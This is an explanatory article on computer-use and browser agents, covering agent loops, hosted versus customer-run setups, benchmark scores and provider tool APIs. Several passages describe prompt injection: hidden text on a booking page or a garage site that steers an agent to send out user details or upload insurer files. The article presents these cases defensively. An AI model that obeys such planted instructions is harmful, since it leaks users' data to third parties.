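# Provider-hosted and customer-run computer-use and browser agents

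## Computer-use agents and the places where they can run

A computer-use agent is an AI model in a loop that lets it operate a browser or desktop through the buttons, menus and text fields on the screen. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works only in web pages. People use these agents for tasks such as filling in forms, comparing flights, updating customer records and testing websites. Because the agent works through the on-screen interface, it can use software that has no API (a connection through which programs exchange data directly).

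The provider is the company that serves the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The customer is the developer or organisation that builds or runs an agent on the provider's model. The user is the person the agent acts for, who may also be the customer. An insurer that builds a claims agent is a customer, and the clerks who give the agent its work are users. Someone who asks ChatGPT to find a restaurant table is also a user, with no customer in between.

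An agent's clicks pass through software and take effect on a computer. Who runs the software and the computer largely determines what the provider can see and stop, and how much a mistaken or hijacked agent can reach.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and images and outputs text, so it cannot press a button by itself. A second program, the harness, has to connect it to a screen. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the user's instruction and the history so far. The model answers with an action request, which names a click, a keystroke or a script. For example, it might request a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. The request has no effect until the harness executes it in the environment, which is the browser, virtual machine or desktop where actions take effect. (A virtual machine is a simulated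 computer that runs as a program on a real one.) The screen then changes, the harness takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats.

*Computer-Using Agent* (OpenAI, 2025) described the cycle as perception, reasoning and action. In the reasoning step, the model writes out its reasoning about the current and earlier screenshots before requesting the next action. This can help it detect that a menu failed to open or that the last click hit the wrong target.

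A browser agent can receive the page's text and a list of its controls instead of a picture. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 actions for the Claude model, including dragging, waiting and zooming in on small print. Claude can request several actions in one turn. OpenAI advises developers to let its GPT-6 Astra model write code, so that a single request can contain a series of clicks and conditions for making them.

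The cycle ends when the model returns an answer without an action request or when the harness reaches a limit. Anthropic's sample code stops after 10 rounds unless the developer changes the number, and OpenAI's stops after 20.

### Booking an appointment, step by step

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* includes finding an appointment at a DMV, the office that issues driving licences in many US states, among the jobs it suggests to users. Suppose a user wants the earliest weekday morning slot to renew a licence, within ten miles of home. The harness opens the booking site and sends the first screenshot. The model asks to click the button for new appointments, click in the postcode box and type the postcode, then requests another screenshot, which shows three offices. The nearest has only afternoon slots, but the model can learn this only by requesting a click on that office's calendar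 and reading the next screenshot. It requests the back button, opens the second office's calendar and finds a slot at 9:20 on a Thursday. It selects the slot and fills in the user's name and phone number.

The last click books the slot and so commits the user. Before making it, a well-built agent stops for a confirmation, a pause in which a person must approve an action before the harness executes it. OpenAI designed ChatGPT's cloud browser to ask for confirmation before bookings, payments and other steps that are hard to reverse. If the user approves, the harness executes the click, the next screenshot shows a reference number, and the model ends the loop by reporting that number in plain text.

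The site might require an account, which would complicate the job. One solution is a takeover, a mode in which the user operates the agent's browser directly, for example to log in, and then returns control to the agent.

The other complication is prompt injection, which is text or images in a page or file meant to make the agent follow someone other than its user. On the booking site, a line in small grey type might tell automated assistants to enter the visitor's details on another page first. The attack can work because the model receives both the page's words and the user's words as input, and it sometimes misjudges which of them carry authority. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows commands on a webpage or in an image even when they conflict with its instructions.

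### Model, harness and environment

In this booking, the model computes the next request, the harness executes it, and the request takes effect in the environment. A different company could run each part, and the user might notice little difference. The parts also do not share memory. OpenAI cautions that a developer who resumes the model's side of a conversation the next day does not get back the browser session or the login, because those belong to the environment.

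An agent is provider-hosted if the provider runs both the harness and the environment. It is customer-run if the customer runs the harness in an environment they own or rent. The table shows who runs each part in five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Model | Harness | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (2025) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Remote browser at OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | OpenAI | OpenAI | Remote computer at OpenAI |
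| Claude computer use tool | Anthropic | The customer's own application | Container, virtual machine or desktop that the customer owns or rents |
| ChatGPT desktop app | OpenAI | OpenAI's app, on the user's computer | The user's own programs and browser, or a browser inside the app |
| Open-source agent with a locally run model | The user's own hardware | Open-source program on the user's computer | The user's computer, or a virtual machine on it |

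Operator and the cloud browser are provider-hosted. The Claude computer use tool is the clearest customer-run case. The customer's application receives each request from Claude, carries it out and sends back the result, so Claude never connects to the environment.

OpenAI writes the desktop app's harness, but the harness runs on the user's machine and can act on what is there, so the app fits neither definition. On a Mac, according to OpenAI, it needs permissions for screen recording and accessibility. The app also has its own browser, which OpenAI says does not share the user's Chrome profile. A separate extension connects the agent to Chrome, with its open tabs and existing logins. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for programmers. *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can open apps, click and type on the user's own Mac.

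In the last row, the model runs on hardware that the user controls, so no provider is involved. Open-source harnesses such as OpenClaw can also connect to a provider's model. An agent set up that way is customer-run, much like the one in the third row.

Computer-use agents are better classified first by who runs the harness and then by who runs the environment, because sorting them by whether they run in the cloud or on the user's own machine puts some in the wrong place. For example, customers who don't want to maintain browsers can rent them. OpenAI lists Browserbase, Browser Use, Daytona and E2B as companies whose remote browsers or desktops a developer can connect to its models. These sessions run in a data centre, as ChatGPT's cloud browser does, but the customer's code decides whether to execute each click, and OpenAI receives only the screenshots or page text that this code returns.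 With the desktop app, everything except the model is on the user's computer, but the provider's software still carries out the actions.

### From the first beta to late 2026

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta for developers in October 2024. It was customer-run from the start, because the model could output commands such as clicks, but developers had to supply the computer environment to carry them out.

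In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, to US subscribers on its most expensive plan. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), the company described a remote browser that the user could take over at any point, and said it would release the underlying model to developers later. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT under the name ChatGPT agent and announced that the separate site would close within weeks.

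These early agents were unreliable. Operator's model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test in which an agent works in a real operating system. The previous best was 22.0%, and people completed 72.4%. In a handful of trials that OpenAI published, success also depended heavily on phrasing. Asked to find a London concert hall for 150 people under a price limit, the agent succeeded 3 times in 10. When the prompt specified the hours and mentioned the site's filters, it succeeded 8 times in 10.

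By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each sold both hosted and customer-run access, or something close to it. OpenAI's hosted product is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT where users delegate longer tasks. It has been able to sign in to websites since August 25, 2026, as Notebookcheck reported in *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. OpenAI also offers developers a browser that it hosts and, separately, tools that control the customer's own browser or desktop. Anthropic announced in *Build production agents with computer use* that it had moved its computer use tool out of beta and added one for web pages alone. Claude Code provides computer use on the user's own machine.

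### What the agents can do now

The best agents have passed the human score from 2025 on short tasks. The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. On OSWorld-Verified, a later revision, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top system at 90.2% as of August 2026. The appointment booking above is roughly as long as these tasks, and a current agent should usually complete it if the website doesn't block it.

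Longer tasks are harder for agents, and their scores need more careful interpretation. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the tasks in the first version. In one, the agent must file an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal, trace the order through an email account and a bank site, and respond to a new message that changes the task halfway through. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, explains that the full-completion score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes.

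Partial scores and full-completion scores can differ widely. An agent filing an expense claim might get 25 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints right but attach the wrong receipt and skip the final submission. It would earn a partial score of 93% and no credit for completion, and the user's claim would still be unfiled. Full completion is the more useful measure for someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a task.

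In June 2026 the best agent that XLANG Lab tested, running on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Scores have since risen quickly. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 32.0% full completion with a partial score of 66.9%, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% with a partial score of 77.9%. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its run, so Fable's full-completion figure may be somewhat too high.

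The newest results come from a revised test, OSWorld 2.1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) records that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives the model's partial score on the offline part of the test as 89.3%, compared with 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 83.5% for Fable 5.1, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 therefore scores about six points higher than Fable 5.1, which fully completed 41.7% of the earlier test. Fable 5.2's full-completion rate is probably higher than 41.7%, but very likely still far below 89%.

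The agents are also fast. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra can navigate web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). Measurements give this some support. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in simulated timings on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took roughly 75. A skilled person's median time per task on the full test is a little over an hour and a half.

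Benchmark scores contain errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the automatic grader rejected a valid result. If that rate held for a model that scored 86% on OSWorld-Verified, correcting the wrong verdicts would raise its score by about two points. Qian checked only failures, so the audit does not show how many passes were wrong.

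The ways agents fail have changed since Operator. XLANG Lab found that agents mostly handle individual clicks well, but lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives partway through a task, guess when they should ask the user, and skip checking their work. The agents spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. Qian's audit also found more failures of planning and checking than of execution. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals, still lists click errors among their failures, though. Claude Opus 5, one of the best performers, scored 75.7% on this stricter measure, against 83.4% on ordinary OSWorld.

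In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The tasks were not specifically about operating a screen, but the finding fits the gap between partial and full completion.

An agent that guesses poses a different risk from one that cannot find a button. In the DMV example, it might book an appointment at the right time but the wrong office, and none of the action requests the harness executed would show any sign of the mistake.

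## Agents that work in the provider's cloud

With a provider-hosted agent, the user supplies a request and a few decisions, and the provider's computers do everything else except run the third-party websites the agent visits. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser is a useful example because OpenAI has documented it in some detail and outsiders have tested it. OpenAI includes it in all paid ChatGPT plans except the low-cost Go plan.

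### One task from request to result

OpenAI says users can delegate jobs such as comparing plans in a utility account. Suppose a user asks, from a phone, whether another plan from the same electricity supplier would have cost less over the past year. The user says the monthly bills are in a connected Gmail account and tells the agent to switch plans if the saving is more than $100.

The request goes to OpenAI's servers. In *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, Shlok (2026) worked out much of what happens there by probing the product from outside, about three weeks after its launch on July 9, 2026. Work uses the harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a microVM (a lightweight virtual machine that starts quickly), where the agent can save files and run programs. On the Pro plan, the microVM had 8 processors and 20 GB of memory. The web browser runs outside the microVM as a separate Chrome service.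 The harness operates the browser remotely and can move files between it and the microVM.

The agent can get the bills without opening the browser. A connected app links the harness to a service such as Gmail, so the harness can search the user's messages directly. Google's servers run the search and return twelve bills, and the agent adds up the electricity use with a short program on the microVM. ChatGPT may use an app or plugin instead of the browser when one can do the job, and the user does not have to choose between them. The choice depends on what the user has installed. When Shlok asked for flights and hotels, Work used web search instead of the several travel plugins that were available but not installed, even when the request named Expedia.

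The electricity supplier has no plugin, so the agent has to use the browser to look up plans and prices. By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve each new website before opening it. It pauses again at the login page, where the user signs in through a form that keeps the password from the model.

After that the user can turn the phone off. The model, harness, microVM and browser all run remotely, so the agent keeps reading the supplier's plan pages and copying prices into a spreadsheet. It stops when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, so a task left running may not finish. If the supplier asks for a security code after the user has gone to bed, the agent will still be waiting for it in the morning.

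The agent can also get stuck. For example, the supplier's price calculator may have a slider that the agent can't set. ChatGPT then asks the user to take over and provides a link that opens the remote browser on their phone or computer. The user can request this link at any time. During the takeover, the user moves the slider by hand, but the page is still open in the cloud, so the supplier's website still receives its traffic from there.

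Suppose the agent finds a plan that would have saved $140. The user authorised the switch in the original request, but the agent still asks for confirmation in the chat before changing a contract. Once the user approves, the supplier's computers change the plan. OpenAI doesn't control the supplier's records, so a user who regrets the switch has to take it up with the supplier.

The result appears in the conversation, and the user can open it on a different device from the one they used to start the task. On the web and in the desktop app, Shlok could also replay a timeline of the browser's earlier states. OpenAI tells users to check the result and its sources before relying on them. Here that would mean checking that the agent counted all twelve bills and compared plans available at the user's address.

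### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

Operator, OpenAI's first hosted agent, had only the remote browser. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*, Operator could fill in forms and place orders on websites. It could have read the electricity supplier's plans, but it could not have run a program on a year of bills.

ChatGPT agent, which replaced it in July 2025, came with a full virtual computer. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* lists its tools as a visual browser, a text browser for simpler lookups, a terminal for running commands, and direct access to APIs. The terminal had only limited network access. Connectors, the forerunners of today's connected apps, let the agent search services such as Gmail and GitHub. The virtual computer kept the task's context when the agent switched tools, so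 the agent could find a figure on a website and then use it in a calculation.

The added tools also gave the agent access to the user's mail and documents, as well as web pages. But OpenAI kept ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations off for the agent at launch, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. A year later, Shlok found that each new task in Work began with a profile of the user and a summary of recent tasks and files.

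When Work's cloud browser launched in July 2026, it was more restricted than the one in its predecessor, ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT agent let users log in to websites through a special browser view, while Work's browser was for public pages only. OpenAI told users that the browser would not accept passwords or complete payments, and that a task would stop if a site required either, so the task in the electricity example would have stopped at the login page.

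About three weeks after launch, Shlok signed in to Google in the cloud browser during one task and found that a new task was still signed in. The July help page had said that saved cookies would not allow this, so either the restriction was looser in practice or OpenAI had quickly relaxed it.

OpenAI introduced the sign-in form on August 25, about seven weeks after launch. The next day, Voorhees (2026) reported mixed results in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. The feature did not work in Safari on a Mac. Some websites blocked the login, and in other cases the agent asked the user to take over, but the remote browser froze or the login panel never appeared.

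An iPhone worked better. On a site that needed only a username and password, Voorhees signed in and the agent answered questions from the account's data. Apple's affiliate dashboard required several CAPTCHAs, which Voorhees solved by hand during a takeover, and the agent then collected and analysed the figures. Both logins carried over to the Mac because they were held in the cloud browser rather than on either device. This was one person's trial the day after release, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the faults since. It suggests that, at that point, getting into a website was harder for the agent than doing the work once signed in.

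### Hosted agents for developers

Since September 10, 2026, developers have been able to build their own agents on the Codex harness. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), the company runs and maintains the harness, and developers choose whether the agent's commands run in a sandbox (an isolated computer) at OpenAI, in a sandbox from a partner such as Cloudflare, Modal or E2B, or on their own machines.

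These sandboxes are mainly for running code and working with files. OpenAI added computer use on September 29 through a browser that it hosts, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The developer's application handles website approvals and sign-in.

An insurer might build a claims agent that uses this browser to look up a repair estimate on a garage's website. OpenAI would run the model, harness and browser, so the agent would be provider-hosted even though the insurer built it. When the agent asks to open the garage's site, the Agents API sends the request to the insurer's application, which can show it to a clerk or apply a fixed rule. This is the main difference from ChatGPT Work, where the user answers such requests in ChatGPT.

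#### What the developer controls

OpenAI gives developers three network settings for its hosted Linux sandbox. The default allows all outbound connections, and a second setting blocks them all. The third allows only the hosts on a list of 1 to 100 exact names, without wildcards. Subdomains and redirect destinations need their own entries. If the insurer lists claims.example.com and that site redirects visitors to login.example.com, the sandbox will block the second address until the insurer adds it. Developers can save these settings in a template, and a session that uses the template cannot loosen them.

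These settings may not govern the hosted browser. OpenAI documents the browser in a separate guide to computer use, and in ChatGPT Work, at least, the browser runs outside the agent's sandbox. If the Agents API has the same design, an allowlist on the sandbox would stop a script from contacting an unlisted address, but the browser could still open it. A developer who needs a strict boundary should test both the sandbox and the browser.

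The developer has less control over how long a sandbox lasts. A connected sandbox receives regular keep-alive signals, even between turns. If activity and signals both stop for an hour, OpenAI may delete the sandbox, and the developer cannot change that limit. Copies of files that the agent placed in the output folder can still be downloaded if the turn had finished.

Closing the stream of progress messages does not cancel a task. If an insurer's dashboard crashes halfway through a claim, the agent may still be running in OpenAI's cloud, with the same tools and network access as before.

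#### What OpenAI keeps

OpenAI keeps the state of each session so that the agent can continue later without the developer resending the conversation. Developers can delete sessions and published files. The Agents API offers data residency only in the United States and does not support Zero Data Retention, an arrangement for customers who do not want OpenAI to store their content.

If the developer moves the sandbox to its own machines, commands run there, but the harness still manages the session at OpenAI. A hospital that self-hosted its sandbox to keep patient files off OpenAI's computers would still send OpenAI whatever the agent read from those files.

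#### When the harness and the sandbox are in different places

E2B's *OpenAI Agents API* describes how the two sides connect. E2B rents out sandboxes, and the developer runs a small controller program to manage them. When a user sends a task, OpenAI notifies the controller that the session needs a machine. The controller creates an E2B sandbox and starts a Codex program inside it, and that program connects out to OpenAI. The harness can then send commands and receive results over this connection. Starting a session takes about 40 seconds, but follow-up requests reuse the same sandbox and start immediately.

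OpenAI runs the harness and the customer owns or rents the environment, so this arrangement is neither provider-hosted nor customer-run. The customer can shut down the environment or restrict its network access without asking OpenAI. Deleting the session at OpenAI does not stop the sandbox at E2B, so the customer has to clean up both.

### What Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon host

Anthropic's closest equivalent to the Agents API is Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic runs the agent loop and, unless the customer chooses otherwise, the sandbox. As of October 2026, Managed Agents did not offer Anthropic's computer use tool, so an agent could run commands and fetch web pages but could not operate a screen with that tool.

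The customer can add a browser from another company. According to Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents*, the agent loop stays on Anthropic's platform while Cloudflare supplies the sandbox, browser access and control over outgoing traffic. Customers can also run the sandbox themselves, an option that Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes as a public beta.

Anthropic's network rules work much like OpenAI's. OpenAI leaves the sandbox's outbound access open by default, while Anthropic advises customers to allow only listed hosts unless the agent must reach sites they cannot name in advance. Anthropic's unrestricted mode still has a general safety blocklist.

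Anthropic also warns that hosting the sandbox yourself does not limit Claude's web search and web fetch tools. Even if a company put its sandbox behind a strict firewall, the agent could still read pages from anywhere on the web. To prevent this, the company has to set allowed or blocked domains on the tools themselves.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, Anthropic's servers store the conversation history, sandbox state and agent outputs. Transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. Managed Agents is generally not eligible for Zero Data Retention, but Anthropic makes an exception for self-hosted agents under an older version of that arrangement. OpenAI makes no such exception for the Agents API, so moving the sandbox in-house can change what Anthropic keeps but not what OpenAI keeps.

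Google Cloud's *Computer Use* sandboxes provide a browser without an agent. Google starts the browser in an isolated container, and the customer's program controls it. The program can send Google individual commands, such as opening an address or clicking an element. It can also use an existing automation library by connecting through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a standard way for software to control Chrome. An agent built this way is customer-run because the customer runs the harness, even though the browser runs on Google's computers.

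Microsoft's developer tool leaves even more to the customer, whose own application runs the agent loop, according to the *Computer use* guide. Amazon sells access to Claude Managed Agents through Bedrock, its service for using AI models.

| Product | Harness | Where actions take effect | What the agent operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work in the cloud | OpenAI | OpenAI's remote browser and microVM | Web pages, code, files and connected apps |
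| Agents API with the hosted browser | OpenAI | Browser at OpenAI | Web pages |
| Agents API with a partner or self-hosted sandbox | OpenAI | Computer that the customer rents or owns | Code and files |
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic | Sandbox at Anthropic, at a partner or on the customer's machines | Code and files, and web pages if a partner supplies a browser |
| Google Cloud computer use sandbox | Customer | Browser at Google | Web pages |
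| Microsoft computer use tool | Customer | Computer that the customer supplies | Browser or desktop |

OpenAI's hosted browser is the only developer product covered here in which one company runs the model, the harness and a browser that the agent can click through. A product described as "hosted" can include much less than that, so a buyer has to find out which parts the provider hosts. For example, Google's sandbox and OpenAI's harness are both hosted services, but they leave the customer with nearly opposite jobs.

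### What a hosted agent cannot reach

#### Websites that refuse it

A website can block the cloud browser even if the same page works normally in the user's own browser. When Shlok used the cloud browser, Amazon's US site rejected it as an unsupported "session or client", and Google Photos repeatedly timed out when the agent tried to copy a shared album. Both tasks worked in Work's local mode, in which the agent acts on the user's own computer. This suggests that the failures came from the browser's location rather than the model's skill, although two tasks are a small sample and a local browser may differ in other ways, such as having existing logins.

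OpenAI has tried to make its traffic easier for websites to accept. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI signs each request from the cloud browser with a secret key. The website, or a company that filters traffic for it, downloads the matching public key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows the request came from ChatGPT rather than a program imitating it.

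The website's owner still decides whether to let the request through. Vercel, which hosts websites, recognises the cloud browser without any changes by the owner. Owners who use the filtering services Akamai or Cloudflare may have to set a rule to allow it. Owners who want to block the agent can also use the signature to identify it reliably. Akamai still identifies the cloud browser as "ChatGPT Agent", so an owner who blocked the older product under that name has probably blocked the new one too.

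#### CAPTCHAs and unsupported steps

In July 2026, OpenAI warned that a CAPTCHA might end a task. A few weeks later, Shlok found a more flexible rule. The agent could attempt a CAPTCHA with the user's permission, but it was instructed not to keep retrying or to disguise the browser. If the attempt failed, a person had to take over, as Voorhees did on Apple's site.

The cloud browser may also be unable to complete a login or payment step, and OpenAI tells users they may have to finish such a transaction themselves. This takes a minute or two for someone who is watching, but it is a bigger problem for scheduled or overnight work, where one blocked step can hold up everything after it.

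#### Programs and networks on the user's side

The cloud browser has none of the user's open tabs, saved passwords, extensions or existing logins. The agent also can't open programs installed on the user's computer, such as a small firm's desktop accounting software. It can't reach an internal website that works only on the office network either, unless the firm makes the site available in some other way.

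OpenAI advises developers to choose a self-hosted sandbox when an agent needs access to a private network, because the agent's commands then run on a machine inside that network. The agent can use the command line there to query an internal database, but this alone does not let it click through the accounting program's windows.

Individual users can switch to the desktop app, which can act on their own files and programs. The day after Work's launch, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that local tasks stay on the user's computer, and Shlok found no way to move one to the cloud. Users therefore had to decide at the start whether a task needed something on the computer or needed to continue after the computer was off. The small firm could have the agent work through its accounts overnight only if it left the office computer running.

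## Model tools whose actions the customer's software carries out

If a provider's cloud browser can't reach a company's software, the company can run the agent itself. It pays the provider for the model's output, and its own program, called a harness, carries out the model's actions. Suppose an insurer's clerks copy repair invoices into a claims system that works only on the office network and has no API. The entry page has a Save button and fields for the claim number, garage, amount and date. The insurer's developers write a harness, give it a browser inside the network, and connect it to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

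### The exchange between the harness and the model

The harness first sends the provider a request containing the clerk's instruction and a list of the tools the model may use. With OpenAI, the list can contain a single entry of type `computer`, which lets the model answer with clicks and keystrokes as well as text.

The model hasn't seen the entry page yet, so its first answer may just ask for a screenshot. The harness takes one and returns it. The model's next answer might then contain this message:

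```json
{
  "type": "computer_call",
  "call_id": "call_07",
  "actions": [
    { "type": "click", "button": "left", "x": 420, "y": 210 },
    { "type": "type", "text": "C-20417" }
  ],
  "status": "completed"
}
```

The first action would put the cursor in the claim number field, and the second would type the number. A part of the harness called the action handler translates each action into a browser command. OpenAI's and Google's examples both use Playwright, a library for controlling browsers from code. According to *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*, a guide from Browserless, a company that rents out cloud browsers, OpenAI's models write `CTRL` where Playwright uses `Control`, so the handler needs a small dictionary to convert such names.

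Once both actions have run, the harness takes a new screenshot and sends it back under the same `call_id`:

```json
{
  "type": "computer_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_07",
  "output": {
    "type": "computer_screenshot",
    "image_url": "(the image, encoded as text)"
  }
}
```

The harness also sends OpenAI the ID of the previous response, so it doesn't have to resend the whole conversation. Anthropic's sample harness keeps its own copy of the history and sends all of it with each request.

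In the first message, "completed" means only that the model has finished writing the call, as OpenAI explains. Nothing has happened in the claims system yet. If the harness crashes before the click, the insurer's log will contain a completed call even though the form in the claims system is still empty.

Even an executed action may not have the intended effect. The harness could click Save correctly and the claims system could still reject the invoice because the date is in the wrong format. A useful log therefore records when the model wrote each request, when the harness executed it, and whether the invoice later appeared in the claims system.

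If a response isn't marked "completed", the harness has reason to stop. OpenAI tells developers not to execute a partly written action. If a response broke off in the middle of an amount, for example, the harness might enter 12 instead of 1250.

### Anthropic's desktop and browser tools

Anthropic offers two sets of tools, one for whole desktops and one for web pages. Its *Tool reference* calls them client toolsets. Anthropic fixes the name, description and inputs of each tool, and the customer's application runs every call.

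The desktop set is `computer_toolset_20260801`, where the date identifies the version. One entry with that name gives Claude the 17 actions as separate tools. Anthropic's own API accepts only this version for Claude 5.5 and later models, so a customer with an older harness has to update it before switching to one of them.

Claude often returns several actions at once, which Anthropic calls a batch. For one invoice, a batch might click the claim number field, type the number, click the garage field, type the garage's name and take a screenshot. The harness has to run the actions in order and stop at the first failure. If it ignored a failed click on the garage field, the next action would type the garage's name into the claim number field.

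The harness then has to return a result for every action in the batch. It returns a normal result for each action that worked, and the text "OK" is enough for most of these. It returns an error describing the problem for the action that failed, and a fixed sentence for each action after that: "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed." Claude can then plan its next step based on which actions ran. If the harness omits the result for any action, the API rejects its next request.

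A batch of actions can fill in a form and submit it before Claude sees the page again. Anthropic therefore advises customers who use confirmations to check before each action. With only one check at the start, the clerk might see a harmless click but not the Save at the end of the batch.

#### Reading the page instead of the picture

Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a second set with 27 tools switched on and four more that the customer can enable. Claude can still use screenshots, but it can also ask for a text list of the page's controls. For the insurer's form, the harness might return:

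```text
textbox "Claim number" [ref_1]
textbox "Garage" [ref_2]
textbox "Amount" [ref_3]
textbox "Date" [ref_4]
button "Save" [ref_5]
```

Claude can then ask to set the value of `ref_3` directly, without finding the field in a picture or clicking it. The reference still works if a banner loads and pushes the form down the page, whereas a click at the old coordinates could land on something else. A text list of a typical page also often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot (tokens are the units in which providers measure and charge for text and images). Declaring the default tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request.

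The harness tracks which element each reference stands for. References stop being valid when the page changes substantially, and Anthropic's API can't detect this. If Claude uses an outdated reference, the harness should return an error and let Claude read the page again. Claude has to fall back on screenshots and coordinates for interfaces that have no useful list of controls, such as a map drawn as an image or a remote desktop shown inside a web page.

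Anthropic leaves four tools off by default because of their security risks. One runs JavaScript in the page, one uploads files, and the other two read the browser's error log and its network traffic. For example, a garage's website could contain hidden instructions for Claude to attach a file from the insurer's server. If the harness can upload any file it can read, the garage's site could receive customer records. Anthropic tells customers to allow uploads only from a folder that contains nothing but files for the task, and to keep browser downloads out of that folder.

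Turning a tool off removes it from the list that Claude receives, but Claude may still call it by name. Claude may also violate some input limits that Anthropic states to it but does not enforce. The harness has to reject both kinds of request.

### OpenAI's tool and its helper libraries

OpenAI's computer tool can request nine kinds of action, and one call can contain several actions. The harness runs them all and normally returns one screenshot. This exchange is simpler than Anthropic's, but it gives the model less information when something goes wrong. Browserless points out that the result message has no place for the reason an action failed. If the harness blocked a click, the screenshot might look the same as before, and the model might try the same click again. To avoid this, Browserless' sample program ends the run at the first failed action.

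OpenAI's software library includes two helpers that provide the loop, so developers don't have to write it themselves. `ComputerToolset` works with screenshots and mouse or keyboard actions, and `BrowserToolset` works with page text, controls and tabs. The customer supplies a driver, the code that reads the environment and performs the permitted actions.

A driver can permit very few actions, as two of OpenAI's samples show. In one, the model has to open the pickup details for a fictional parcel. The driver permits only screenshots and left clicks inside the boundaries of one control. It checks those boundaries again immediately before clicking, because the page may have moved since the first check. In the other sample, the model makes a visitor badge for someone called Mira. The driver accepts only that name, so it would refuse a different one if hidden text on the page led the model to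 type it.

The insurer could use the same technique to accept only claim numbers from the clerk's list. This is much stronger than an instruction in the prompt because it works even when the model makes a mistake or is hijacked, but it covers only what the developers thought to check. A driver that checks claim numbers but not amounts would still let the agent enter $12,500 for a $1,250 repair.

For jobs where the model needs even less freedom, OpenAI's Decisions API lets an application list every permitted action in full and have the model choose one. An insurer might use it to send each incoming invoice to payment, to the technical team or to a person for review. The application still carries out the chosen action, and should discard the list if the page changes before it does so.

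### Google's scaled coordinates and stated intents

Google's Computer Use tool for its Gemini models follows the same exchange, but expresses positions on a scale from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. The harness has to convert them. On a screen 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, a request to click at x = 450 and y = 120 means:

- horizontal position: 450 ÷ 1,000 × 1,440 = 648 pixels
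- vertical position: 120 ÷ 1,000 × 900 = 108 pixels

A harness that skipped the conversion would click 198 pixels too far left. On a two-column form, the click could easily land in the wrong field.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models give coordinates in screenshot pixels, so the harness doesn't need to convert them if the screenshot is the same size as the screen. But customers often shrink screenshots to save tokens or meet size limits. If the harness halves the width and height before sending the screenshot, it has to double the model's coordinates before clicking.

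Gemini 3 models also attach an `intent` to each action, a short statement of what the action is for. Someone reviewing the log can then see that the agent clicked a button to save an invoice, rather than just a pair of coordinates. But the harness clicks at the given coordinates even if the intent describes something else, so an approval screen should show the control that will be clicked alongside the intent.

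Google has separate lists of actions for browsers, desktops and Android phones. The customer can remove actions and add others, such as a function that hands control to the user. The results sent back to Google's model can include text as well as a screenshot, so the harness can report an error. Google's sample harness records a failed action, then continues to the next one in the same response. A customer who uses that code to fill in forms would benefit from adding Anthropic's rule of stopping at the first failure. Google still labels the tool a preview and recommends close supervision for important tasks.

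| Tool | How the model identifies a control | What the harness returns | How the model learns of a failed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer toolset | Pixels in the screenshot | A result for each action, with images where Claude asked for them | Error text, and a notice for each skipped action |
| Anthropic's browser use tool | A reference from the page's list of controls, or pixels | A result for each action, as text, an image or a list of tabs | Error text, and a notice for each skipped action |
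| OpenAI's computer tool | Pixels in the screenshot | One screenshot after the actions | Only from what the screenshot shows |
| Google's Computer Use | Position on a scale from 0 to 999 | A result for each action, with text and a screenshot | Error text |

### From single clicks to scripts

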